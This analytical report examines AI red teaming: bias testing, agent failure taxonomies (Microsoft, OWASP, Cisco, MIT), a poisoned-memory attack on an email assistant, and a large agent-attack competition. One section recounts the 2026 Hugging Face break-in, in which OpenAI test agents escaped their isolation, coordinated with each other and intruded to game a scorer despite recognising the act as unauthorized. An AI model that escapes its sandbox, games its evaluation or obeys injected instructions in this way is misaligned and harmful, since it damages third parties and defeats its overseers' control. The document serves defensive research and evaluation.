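The experts first discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries. India's group added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's group pointed out that people there respect the old and may be prejudiced against the young, whereas the usual concern is prejudice against the old.

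They then tested four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. The organisers hid the models' names and told the experts to write as ordinary users would, without trying to break the product's defences. For example, someone might ask how to raise concerns with a boss about keeping a new colleague who may soon be pregnant. Each attempt could use up to three prompts, and shorter successful attempts earned more points.

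The experts flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained judges accepted 1,335 of them (60%). In 86% of the accepted cases, the expert needed only one prompt. Gender bias was the most common type, at 26%. In a later online exercise, 308 people flagged another 3,104 answers, and judges accepted 1,887.

The 60% is the rate of agreement between testers and judges. It doesn't show how often the models were biased, because the figures don't include all the prompts that produced nothing worth flagging. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem. A team that tries one successful attack and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 attacks that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, although the model hasn't changed. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) similarly found that the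 amount of discrimination a model seems to show depends heavily on the company's choice of red team or technique.

The comparison between languages needs similar caution. Judges accepted 49% of the answers flagged in English but 67% of those in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that models' safeguards may be weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that the testers' own language skills influenced the result. Stricter marking of the English answers could also explain some of the difference, because IMDA's staff scored those while a judge from each country scored the regional ones.

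IMDA acknowledges other weaknesses. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, for example by asking which was more likely to commit a crime, and the model may have just picked the first one. Some disputed answers were arguably reasonable. For example, when a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, which one tester considered too narrow. Different testers also gave the models different prompts, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

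A team could follow up an accepted answer by repeating the request many times and counting the results. In one such answer, a tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matched local stereotypes. There are six ways to match three such names with three crimes, so a model choosing at random would produce this arrangement in about 10 of 60 stories. If it appeared in 40, the team would have good evidence of bias.

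The exercise was better at discovering biases than at measuring them. Discovery was the harder task for an outsider, because an American tester could run the story 60 times but might never have thought to write it.

### Bias that an attacker causes

All these tests concern bias in ordinary use, but someone could also make a product unfair on purpose. OpenPolicy's *Innovative Leaders' Perspectives on AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes a prejudiced attacker who manipulates an AI system for loan applications so that certain groups do worse. The attacker could be an outsider or a member of the company's own data science team.

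OpenPolicy offers no experiment or real case to support this scenario. However, Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can aim data poisoning at one chosen subject. The attacker could, for instance, add training examples in which good CVs from a particular neighbourhood get low marks. It isn't clear from such general results how much poisoned data this would take, or how often it would work against a commercial product.

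Testers comparing paired CVs could find the effect if they happened to vary the neighbourhood. In one respect this attack is easier to notice than an ordinary backdoor, because the trigger is a common fact about people rather than a secret phrase. But the test wouldn't show that anybody had caused the gap. A product team that assumed the bias was accidental might retrain the model on the same poisoned data.

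Planted text is harder to find before release. An attacker could email an employer a false report that graduates of a certain college are unreliable, with hidden instructions for the employer's AI assistant to rank them last. The assistant would then be unfair only at that company, so the seller's own tests would not reveal the problem. The defences against indirect prompt injection would help, as would regular checks of the employer's shortlists.

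Some attacks lead to an unfair result without treating anyone worse because of who they are. When a candidate hides text in a CV to get an interview, as in David C's example, a better candidate loses a place, but not because of their race or sex. A red team should record this as a security failure, and add a fairness failure only if the attack disadvantages a group.

OpenPolicy wants separate methods for testing security and for testing harms such as bias. That makes sense for measurement, but investigators need both methods when they look for the cause. Fairness specialists can establish that a gap in treatment exists, and security staff can check whether somebody tampered with the data.

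### Should product specifications come first?

Because bias is hard to define and measure, a red team might decide to concentrate on something else. Wang and colleagues, who work at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, argue that red teaming research should prioritise testing against "clear product safety specifications" over "abstract social biases or ethical principles". These specifications state what a particular product must and mustn't do.

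1. No definition of harmful behaviour suits every product. A model that helps novelists may need to write scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse to write.
2. People use a product, with its own tools, interface and purpose, so the risk depends on the product and not only on the model inside it.
3. Red teaming is useful only if the testers know what counts as a failure and how to measure it.
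4. Abstract principles don't tell them this, because people disagree about the principles and their meaning changes with the context.
5. Safety research receives little investment compared with work on making AI more capable, so red teams should choose goals that give developers clear and useful results.

Therefore, product specifications should take priority.

The first three premises are convincing. "Check the assistant for racism" is a poor instruction because two testers could follow it carefully and do completely different things. The fifth is plausible too, since a vague finding can take up a lot of an engineer's time without leading to a fix.

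Wang and colleagues also consider the objection that judging each product only by its own policy may miss risks to society as a whole, and that researchers should perhaps adopt a common standard of harm. They reply that this would require moral judgements on which people don't agree. Their position is milder than the summary suggests, however, because they do want testers to look for gaps in a specification, such as a missing policy on hate speech.

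The fourth premise is the weakest if someone uses the argument to rank fairness low. It is true of fairness in the abstract, but a company can write fairness into the specification. Microsoft did this for quality of service in the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022), published three years before the paper. Product teams must identify the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors. For each measure they choose, they must record any minimum performance that every group should get and the largest acceptable difference between groups. They then test the product against those targets and tell customers about any group for which it may still fall short.

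A specification for the recruiter's assistant could limit the gap in shortlisting rates between two specified groups to one percentage point, measured over 20,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, with its gap of 2.12 points, would fail, while GPT-5.4-mini would probably pass because its gap in the same study was 0.14 points. This requirement is as specific and measurable as anything Wang and colleagues ask for, and by their argument a red team should give it priority.

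The reply is less convincing when people disagree about what the specification should say, because a limit can be testable without being right. Microsoft lets a team set the largest allowed difference in absolute or relative terms, and that choice can decide the result. If an assistant shortlists 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to be shortlisted. The Standard acknowledges that it is "seldom clear" how to make trade-offs between fairness and performance, and tells teams to consult their attorney.

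It also matters who writes the specification. Microsoft's impact assessment template asks teams to consider people affected by a system as well as its users, so it at least covers the applicant. But he isn't the customer and has no say in which groups the company prioritises or how large a gap it accepts. Laws can partly make up for this. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Where there is no such law, a red team that tests only against the company's specification will approve any unfairness the company has chosen to allow.

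A specification also covers only the groups that somebody thought to name. A company that never considered caste could meet every target and still sell an Indian employer a product that favours dominant castes. Open-ended testing by people who know the country is a better way to find that problem, and the company can then add caste to the specification.

Numbers are least useful for detecting demeaning portrayals. An image generator could meet a company's target of showing women as bosses about half the time and still make every one of those women look ridiculous.

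## What new failures appear when the product can act?

Most of the failures described so far did harm only after a person read the output and acted on it. The user had to take the double dose, and the recruiter had to invite the wrong applicants. An agent can take such steps on its own, so a mistake or a malicious instruction can do damage before anyone has read the output.

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI Red Team, lists in detail what can go wrong when a product can act. It starts from five abilities that agents tend to have: acting without supervision, observing their surroundings, changing them, remembering, and working with other agents. The email assistant would probably gain these abilities through new features, namely tools, a memory, permission to act for the user, and other agents to share the work.

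### What each feature strains

A product that can use tools can take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. In one of Bryan and colleagues' examples, a user discussing a single database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. This failure fits poorly in the Impact category, because Microsoft's general scheme describes safety failures in terms of illegal and harmful content, and the harm here comes from an action.

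When an assistant has memory, a failure can appear long after its cause, which makes the procedure harder to record. An instruction that the assistant stores on Monday may take effect on Friday, in a conversation about something else. A tester who clears the assistant's memory before every test will never see this.

The concept of an Actor is harder to apply when an agent has delegated permissions. Suppose a manager asks an agent how to help a struggling employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution, and dismisses the employee without consulting the manager. Nobody stole a password or bypassed a control. The manager's request set off the events, but he asked only for advice.

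The System is harder to define when several agents work together. One agent may read a document marked as confidential and pass the contents to a second agent without the marking. A final check that looks for the marking then lets the contents through. Each agent might pass its own test, so the tester has to examine the whole chain, part of which may belong to another company.

### Microsoft's list of 2025

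The taxonomy is based on failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* explains that the red team catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents, had other groups at Microsoft check the list, and refined it through interviews with outside developers. Since few agents were in wide use, the team also had to consider designs nobody had built yet.

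Bryan and colleagues identify 27 failure modes and illustrate each with a short story. They separately list eight possible effects, including harm to the user, loss of service and "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want. This avoids mixing causes with effects, which is a problem in some older lists.

The taxonomy divides the failure modes into security and safety failures, and also into "novel" and "existing" ones. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act.

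| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as a scheduling agent that favours users in one country | 6 modes, such as a malicious agent that takes the name of a trusted one |
| Existing | 7 modes, such as false statements and a user's emotional attachment to an agent | 10 modes, such as indirect prompt injection and poisoned memory |

An existing failure can be as serious as a novel one. Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures to occur in systems with several agents, so a company with a single email assistant will mostly face existing ones. They also call indirect prompt injection, which they classify as an existing failure, potentially the most significant failure mode for agents.

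The line between safety and security is less clear. In one example, an agent that must keep adding entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old entries to make room. The taxonomy puts this under safety, although the loss of data is a failure of integrity and availability by its own definition. It puts the agent that dismisses an employee under security, although nobody attacked the agent. An engineer looking for cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions would have to search both categories.

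Fairness again has no column of its own, but some entries describe fairness failures. The scheduling agent gives priority to colleagues in the United States because nobody told it how to balance people's needs, and staff elsewhere end up with worse working hours. In another entry, a user keeps expressing misogynistic views to an agent, which stores them in its memory and over time begins to promote them back to him. A fairness test that uses a new account each time would miss this second failure.

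### A test of a poisoned memory

Bryan and colleagues also tested one of their failure modes on an email assistant. They built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it choose what to store in its memory. For each email, it could reply, do nothing or notify the user.

The researchers first sent the assistant an email telling it to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which asked about the code and needed a reply. If the attack worked, the assistant would remember the instruction and apply it to those ten.

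The assistant did so in four cases out of ten. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before every reply, and the success rate rose to over 80%.

Ten emails are too few to give a precise rate. With four successes, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%, and other assistants may store and retrieve memories differently. But the attack's success rate roughly doubled in this test, and the increase is believable because the researchers knew why the first attempts had failed and changed exactly that. A developer might easily make the same change to improve the assistant, since checking past correspondence can help it write better replies.

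The user would also have had little reason to suspect anything, because the assistant handled unrelated emails correctly. The researchers suggest requiring outside confirmation before the assistant stores a memory, and checking whether a stored memory makes sense before the assistant acts on it. The first measure would make the assistant slightly more annoying to use, but it would stop a stranger from giving it standing instructions.

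### Seven additions in 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft published a second version of the taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists four developments that made the revision necessary.

Free software for building agents spread rapidly. One such framework, OpenClaw, came out in January 2026, and a security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the standard way to connect models to outside tools, and the public register of security flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Companies had also begun to sell agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. The red team now had a year of tests on working agents to draw on.

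The new version adds seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a plugin, prompt template or tool description from a third party contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour without changing any code.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal, although the attacker hasn't fully taken it over.
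- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or more authority than it has, and the agent in charge doesn't check.
- **Computer use agent visual attack:** an agent that reads the screen follows instructions in an image or page that looks harmless to a person.
- **Session context contamination:** information that an attacker introduces early in a long session biases the agent's later steps, although no single step triggers a safety control.
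- **MCP or plugin abuse:** a malicious server or plugin exploits the trust built into the protocol, for example to override the behaviour of a trusted one.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals how it works inside, such as which tools it has, and an attacker uses this to plan the next step.

A failure can change category when the product gains new powers, as leaked instructions show. Microsoft says that such a leak is mostly an embarrassment for a simple chatbot. For an agent, the same leak can show an attacker how the system is laid out. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking.

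Some of the new entries overlap. A tool description with hidden instructions could count as a supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse, so two testers might well file the same finding differently. The entries are still useful as reminders of what to test, which is how Microsoft tells red teams to use them.

Over the year of testing, Microsoft's testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure mode. They also often combined indirect prompt injection with poisoned memory, because one successful injection could then affect later sessions. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect without analysing the session as a whole, which most of the systems couldn't do.

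Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "high" rather than counts, so outsiders can't tell whether "high" means a third of the products or nearly all of them. It says the tests confirmed some of the predictions from 2025 and falsified others, but it doesn't identify the false ones in its announcement. Identifying them would have been useful, since other companies had been planning tests from the first list for over a year.

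Six of the announcement's seven additions describe something an attacker does or exploits, and the seventh matters mainly because it helps attackers. None covers agents that exceed their instructions when nobody has interfered with them.

### What OWASP lists instead

In December 2025, OWASP published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks for agents separate from its list for language models. More than 100 people contributed, and the research and review took over a year, according to OWASP's announcement (2025). OWASP says the entries reflect what early users of agents have already experienced, whereas Microsoft's first version was largely a forecast.

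The table compares how the two organisations classify six failures.

| Failure | Microsoft | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants an instruction in an agent's memory | Memory poisoning (2025) | Memory and context poisoning |
| Someone redirects an agent to another goal | Goal hijacking (2026) | Agent goal hijack |
| A false message misleads other agents | Agent impersonation (2025), inter-agent trust escalation (2026) | Insecure inter-agent communication |
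| One false signal spreads through a chain of automated steps | No separate entry | Cascading failures |
| An agent pursues a purpose nobody gave it | Mainly an effect, "agent misalignment" | Rogue agents |
| A scheduling agent favours one country | Harms of allocation (2025) | None |

OWASP's list is for security, so it has no category for the scheduling agent. But it does have a separate entry, "rogue agents", for agents that go wrong by themselves. OWASP associates these with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and gives a "meltdown" at the coding platform Replit as an example.

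The entry is rather broad, however. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as covering agents that are compromised or misaligned. If an agent is compromised, the company must find out how the attacker got in, but a misaligned agent may involve no attacker, and the company may have to look at how the developer trained it. A red team using this entry should record which of the two problems it has found.

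### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

The best public figures on how often attacks on agents succeed come from a competition held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, each with its own tools and rules. In one, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a user identified as 14 years old.

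The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. Because people usually try several times, the organisers also calculated the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded, which averaged 12.7%. They sorted the violations into four classes.

| Class of violation | User asks directly | Attacker plants text in outside material | All sessions |
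|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks private information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopts a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not measured | 7.0% |
| Produces prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Takes a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All classes | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

In the last class, prohibited actions, users who asked directly succeeded in only 4.2% of sessions, the lowest rate in the table. When attackers hid the request in material that the agent read, the rate was almost nine times as high. A team that tested only what users type would wrongly conclude that this was the agent's safest area, when it was the most exposed.

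These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed against a real product, because the tools were simulated and the participants were skilled, competed for prize money and faced no risk of arrest. The comparison between direct and planted requests is more reliable than the individual rates because the gap is so large, but the two kinds of attack may have involved different settings.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and used them to test 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. On a single attempt, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models did so for nearly all the behaviours. Since every attack had already worked at least once, these rates reflect performance against a well-prepared attacker.

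Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer, so a company couldn't rely on a better model to solve the problem. But all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The classes should stay useful for longer than these results. The organisers gave prohibited actions their own class, so they could count a wrongful purchase without labelling it harmful content.

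Every failure in the competition came from a deliberate attack, so the results don't measure how often an agent breaks its rules when nobody is trying to make it do so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company didn't know which model was responsible, and that the event matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

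OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company didn't intend to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

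OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. They came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

No human told the agents to do this. The trouble seems to have started with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for a way to get a passing score without solving it.

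The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got it, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

OpenAI reproduces the written reasoning of an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to the solution. METR likewise found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. These August reports make it hard to accept Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be right.

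METR's investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. But the broad findings match OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

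The incident also provides little evidence of how often a product would do this. OpenAI reports that, in its preliminary experiments, its usual product instructions and software made its own models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Even if that figure is right, a rare failure has many chances to happen in a product with millions of users.

### Actor, Weakness or something new?

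Hugging Face was a third party to the test. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products, so a red team that considered only promises to customers would have had nothing to record. Even a team that considered third parties would have trouble filling in Microsoft's five parts. The System was a group of agents and the Impact was a break-in, but it isn't obvious where to put the cause.

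One option is to treat the agents as the Actor. Hugging Face did this before it knew whose agents they were. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, which would have made sense against any intruder. OpenAI also compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", were new, but the methods were not. A defender who classifies the incident as an intrusion can therefore reuse much of what the profession already knows.

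Calling the agents an Actor has a disadvantage, because an Actor is normally a person whom the red team imitates. The label puts the agents outside the product, as if they had attacked OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, and makes it easier to forget that OpenAI built them. OpenAI chose their training, tasks and safeguards, and only OpenAI could change these.

The main argument for filing the agents' behaviour under Weakness is that OpenAI traces it to causes engineers can work on. During training, models sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by forbidden means, and they increasingly tried to probe their surroundings. They also learned to keep going for a very long time. On this view, the Actor is the innocent employee who started the test, much as an ordinary user sets off the doubled dose. The weaknesses are the models' training, the impossible tasks and the inadequate isolation, all of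 which can be fixed.

But a weakness usually causes harm only when someone exploits it, whereas these agents looked for weaknesses in other systems. On 5 and 6 July, after an earlier intrusion into its own research systems, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet. An engineer who treats the problem as a single flaw may think it is fixed after closing only one of many routes.

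A new category, such as "unauthorised action by the system", would answer both objections. OpenAI itself says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and OWASP's "rogue agents" is close to such a category. The new category would also help with planning, because a grid of hostile outsiders, hostile users and innocent users has no row for a product that takes unauthorised action on its own. The existing lists cover the incident only in pieces. Microsoft's first version has an entry for agents that put their objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems, another for poor isolation, and an effect called "impact outside intended environment".

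The boundaries of a new category would be hard to draw, though. The agent that deleted a table had misunderstood its user, which is a different problem from knowingly going beyond a task, and testers often can't tell from the action alone which of the two happened. According to OpenAI, one of the Hugging Face agents stopped because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent was acting without human direction, but also responding to something very like an injected instruction.

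A red team can use both Actor and Weakness here, because they serve different purposes. Testers use the Actor entry to see whose behaviour to reproduce, and it can reasonably name "the system itself" alongside whoever gave it the task. The training and the isolation should be listed as separate weaknesses so that engineers know what to repair. Microsoft's scheme already allows several weaknesses for one event, so it would need only a wider definition of Actor. That is a smaller change than adding a category, and it keeps the incident comparable with ordinary break-ins.

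The wider definition also suggests a test that an attacker-based list would leave out. A tester could leave somebody else's password in an old message in the mailbox, then ask the email assistant to fetch an invoice from a supplier's website without giving it a login. The assistant should report that it can't get the invoice. If it uses the password, the product has failed, even though the request was honest and every message was genuine.

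## How complete and consistent are the published typologies?

Google's list of attacks has no category for a doubled dose, and OWASP's list for agents has no category for a scheduling agent that favours one country. Both organisations wrote for security staff, so these gaps aren't surprising. Some newer schemes are described as covering several objectives, and a red team needs a way to check this before adopting one.

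### Five tests

Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, have worked on how to build taxonomies in general. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) examined 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and couldn't identify the method used to develop them in 30 of the papers.

In their definition, a taxonomy consists of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, and every case has exactly one value in each dimension. The grid of three actors and three broken promises meets this condition for the doubled dose. But an outsider's hidden text that inserts slurs into a reply breaks both the security and safety promises, so the case needs two values in one dimension. A team can solve this by making each promise a separate dimension with the values "kept" and "broken". The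 three promises then have seven combinations in which at least one is broken, so three actors give 21 combinations instead of nine.

Nickerson and colleagues aim for a useful taxonomy because they think nobody can define the best or correct one. They want it to be concise, to separate cases that differ, to include all known cases, to leave room for new ones, and to explain something about the cases it sorts. For a red team, these ideas suggest five tests:

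1. The typology has a place for every known case.
2. Its classes don't overlap within a dimension.
3. Two people file the same case alike.
4. It can grow.
5. It helps someone decide what to do.

A red team needs the third test because several people file its findings, but Nickerson and colleagues don't include it among their conditions for finishing a taxonomy. They do require at least one real case under every value, and would remove a value that has none. That condition suits a red team badly, because a value with no cases may be the most useful one. It can point to a failure that nobody has looked for yet.

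The last test depends on who will use the typology. Nickerson and colleagues tell designers to decide on the purpose first. In their example of sorting computers, a buyer who cares about speed needs different dimensions from one who cares about what the machine can do. They also admit that the only sure way to tell whether a taxonomy is useful may be to see whether people use it.

### What practitioners added

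*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at IBM Research, is an early attempt to build a typology around the needs of working red teams. It is a tree of attacks that fit into a single input, so it isn't meant for conversations that go wrong over several turns.

They add direct injections to jailbreaks and indirect injections. In a direct injection, the user's prompt overrides the instructions from the product's maker, for example by getting the model to reveal them. Such a prompt need not defeat any safeguard, because the maker may never have told the model to keep those instructions secret.

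Rawat and colleagues also argue that a company can't define a failure without knowing where people will use the product. A question about how to build a bomb may be malicious in a general chatbot but legitimate in a product for a defence organisation. They also give the less convincing example that a shop's chatbot needs tests with toxic input, while an application that summarises internal documents probably doesn't. But an angry employee could put slurs into a shared document, and the application might repeat them to everyone who asks for a summary.

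They consider it impractical to cover every attack and every harm, and advise teams to start with those that are likely and severe. They also complain that academic researchers often stop once a single attack succeeds. A company expects some attacks to succeed and needs to know whether they would cause harm. For example, a researcher may count a jailbreak as successful when a model asked for malware produces nonsensical code, even though that code is harmless.

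This advice makes the first test more realistic. A typology for an email assistant needs a place for every known failure that the assistant could have, but it can leave out attacks on a self-driving car's sensors.

### Cisco's attempt at one framework for everything

A year later, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, tried to cover far more. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published their framework in December 2025. It has four levels:

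- An objective is what the attacker wants, such as goal hijacking, which makes the system pursue the attacker's goal. There are 19 objectives.
- A technique is a method of attack, such as indirect prompt injection. There are 40.
- A subtechnique is a variant of a technique, such as an injection in disguised wording. There are 112.
- A procedure is the exact set of steps and tools. The framework doesn't list procedures, because they are too numerous and change too quickly.

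The subtechniques include 25 types of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice. Separate lists cover 22 threats to the supply chain and 14 threats to software that uses MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools.

Chang and colleagues name five design principles for their framework. It treats attacks and harmful content together, because an attacker may use a prompt injection to get a model to write hate speech. It follows a product from data collection to incident response. It includes failures that arise when agents use tools or work together. It covers images, sound, video and sensor readings as well as text. Finally, it should give engineers, managers and compliance staff a shared vocabulary.

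The report also marks other schemes on seven points, such as content safety, the supply chain and systems with several agents. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and OWASP's lists each get one full "yes", while Cisco's own framework gets seven. Some of the criticism is fair, since ATLAS and the OWASP lists include little about harmful content. But Cisco chose the seven points, which closely follow its own design principles, and did the marking itself.

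Chang and colleagues define AI safety partly as behaving fairly, yet fairness isn't one of the seven, and the framework's full list of classes has none for unequal treatment. An assistant that ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower produces neither hate speech nor harassment, so a tester would have nowhere to file the result. The doubled dose fits under "Hallucinations / Misinformation", but it is odd to call a mistake a subtechnique when Chang and colleagues define the top level as an attacker's goals.

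The framework is weaker at keeping its categories distinct. A scam script could go under "Scams and Deception", "Cyber Abuse" (which includes social engineering) or "Spam / Scam / Social Engineering Generation" (which belongs to a different objective). Chang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by saying that a technique may serve several objectives, although they assign each technique to only one. For example, they put detection evasion under supply chain compromise, although it helps with nearly every other objective.

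The numbering is inconsistent too. In the main text, OB-002 is data theft and OB-005 is system manipulation. In the appendix, OB-002 is jailbreak and OB-005 is persistence, where an attack leaves a lasting change in the system's memory or configuration. Two testers using different pages of the report could therefore give the same finding different numbers. Cisco keeps an up-to-date list online, so a team that uses the numbers should at least record which version it used.

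### MIT's two classifications

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles risks from existing lists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the project, which had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026. They sort the risks in two ways because they found that some lists describe how a risk arises and others the harm it does.

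The classification by cause has three dimensions: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk (entity), whether the outcome was expected (intent), and whether the risk arises before or after release (timing). Each dimension also has the value "other". The doubled dose would be classified as AI, unintentional and after release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably be classified as AI and intentional, because "intentional" here means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The entity dimension therefore covers products that act on their own.

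The classification by domain sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. Its seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. Two subdomains cover fairness, one for unfair discrimination and misrepresentation and one for unequal performance across groups, so the case of the applicant with the foreign-sounding name is easy to classify.

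The average source covers 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%), and coverage ranges from 1 to 20. The average has barely changed since the project began in 2024, when MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported 34% of the 23 subdomains then in use. The highest coverage has risen from 70% to 83%.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk or a single industry, so very narrow lists don't explain the low average. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a source is poor. A red team testing an email assistant doesn't need to consider the carbon emissions of data centres or the rights of AI systems. The 24 subdomains also come largely from pooling the sources, so a document would have to cover nearly everything in the others to get a full score. The scores don't account for harms that all 74 documents omit.

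The figures for single subdomains are more useful to a red team. In 2024, 63% of the documents covered unfair discrimination, more than the share that covered privacy, so Cisco can't have left discrimination off its list because the risk was little known. Only 7% of the documents in the current collection cover risks from several agents working together, so a team that builds multi-agent products will get little help from most published lists.

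The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that others have used it to track incidents, compare companies' safety frameworks and build governance tools. This is some evidence that people find it useful, although the project selected the examples itself. The repository's main limitation for decision-makers is that it doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a red team can use it to find gaps but not to rank them.

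### One CV under three schemes

Suppose an AI recruiting assistant ranks 200 CVs, and the recruiter invites the top five applicants to interview. One applicant's CV contains hidden instructions to rank him first. The assistant follows them, so the applicant who would have come fifth drops to sixth and loses her interview.

| Scheme | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's five parts | The assistant (System), the cheating applicant (Actor), indirect prompt injection (technique), a model that confuses text with instructions (Weakness), a false ranking (Impact) | The woman who lost her interview |
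| Cisco's framework | Goal hijacking (objective), indirect prompt injection (technique), instruction manipulation or obfuscation (subtechnique) | The damage, and who suffered it |
| MIT's classifications | Human, intentional, after release; either an attack on an AI system or fraud | The method of attack, and so what to repair |

Microsoft's record would help an engineer most, because it includes both the weakness and what happened. Cisco's is more precise about the method, and a team could copy its terms into Microsoft's record. A tester using Cisco's scheme could add "Hallucinations / Misinformation" to describe the false ranking, but that would suggest the model had made a mistake by itself.

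MIT's record is too general to guide repairs, since an attack on an AI system could equally be a poisoned model. Its fraud class covers the use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, which implies that someone else lost out, but none of the three schemes has a field for the person harmed.

If there were no hidden text and the assistant put the same man first because it favours local-sounding names, the woman would still lose her interview. Under MIT's scheme, this is unfair discrimination by an AI system. Under Microsoft's, it is a safety failure with an innocent recruiter as the Actor, while Cisco's has no entry for it.

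### Would two people file it alike?

Two careful testers using the same scheme might still disagree about how to classify the CV. In Cisco's framework, one could choose "instruction manipulation" because the text contains instructions, and the other "obfuscation" because the text is invisible. In MIT's, one could classify it as an attack and the other as fraud.

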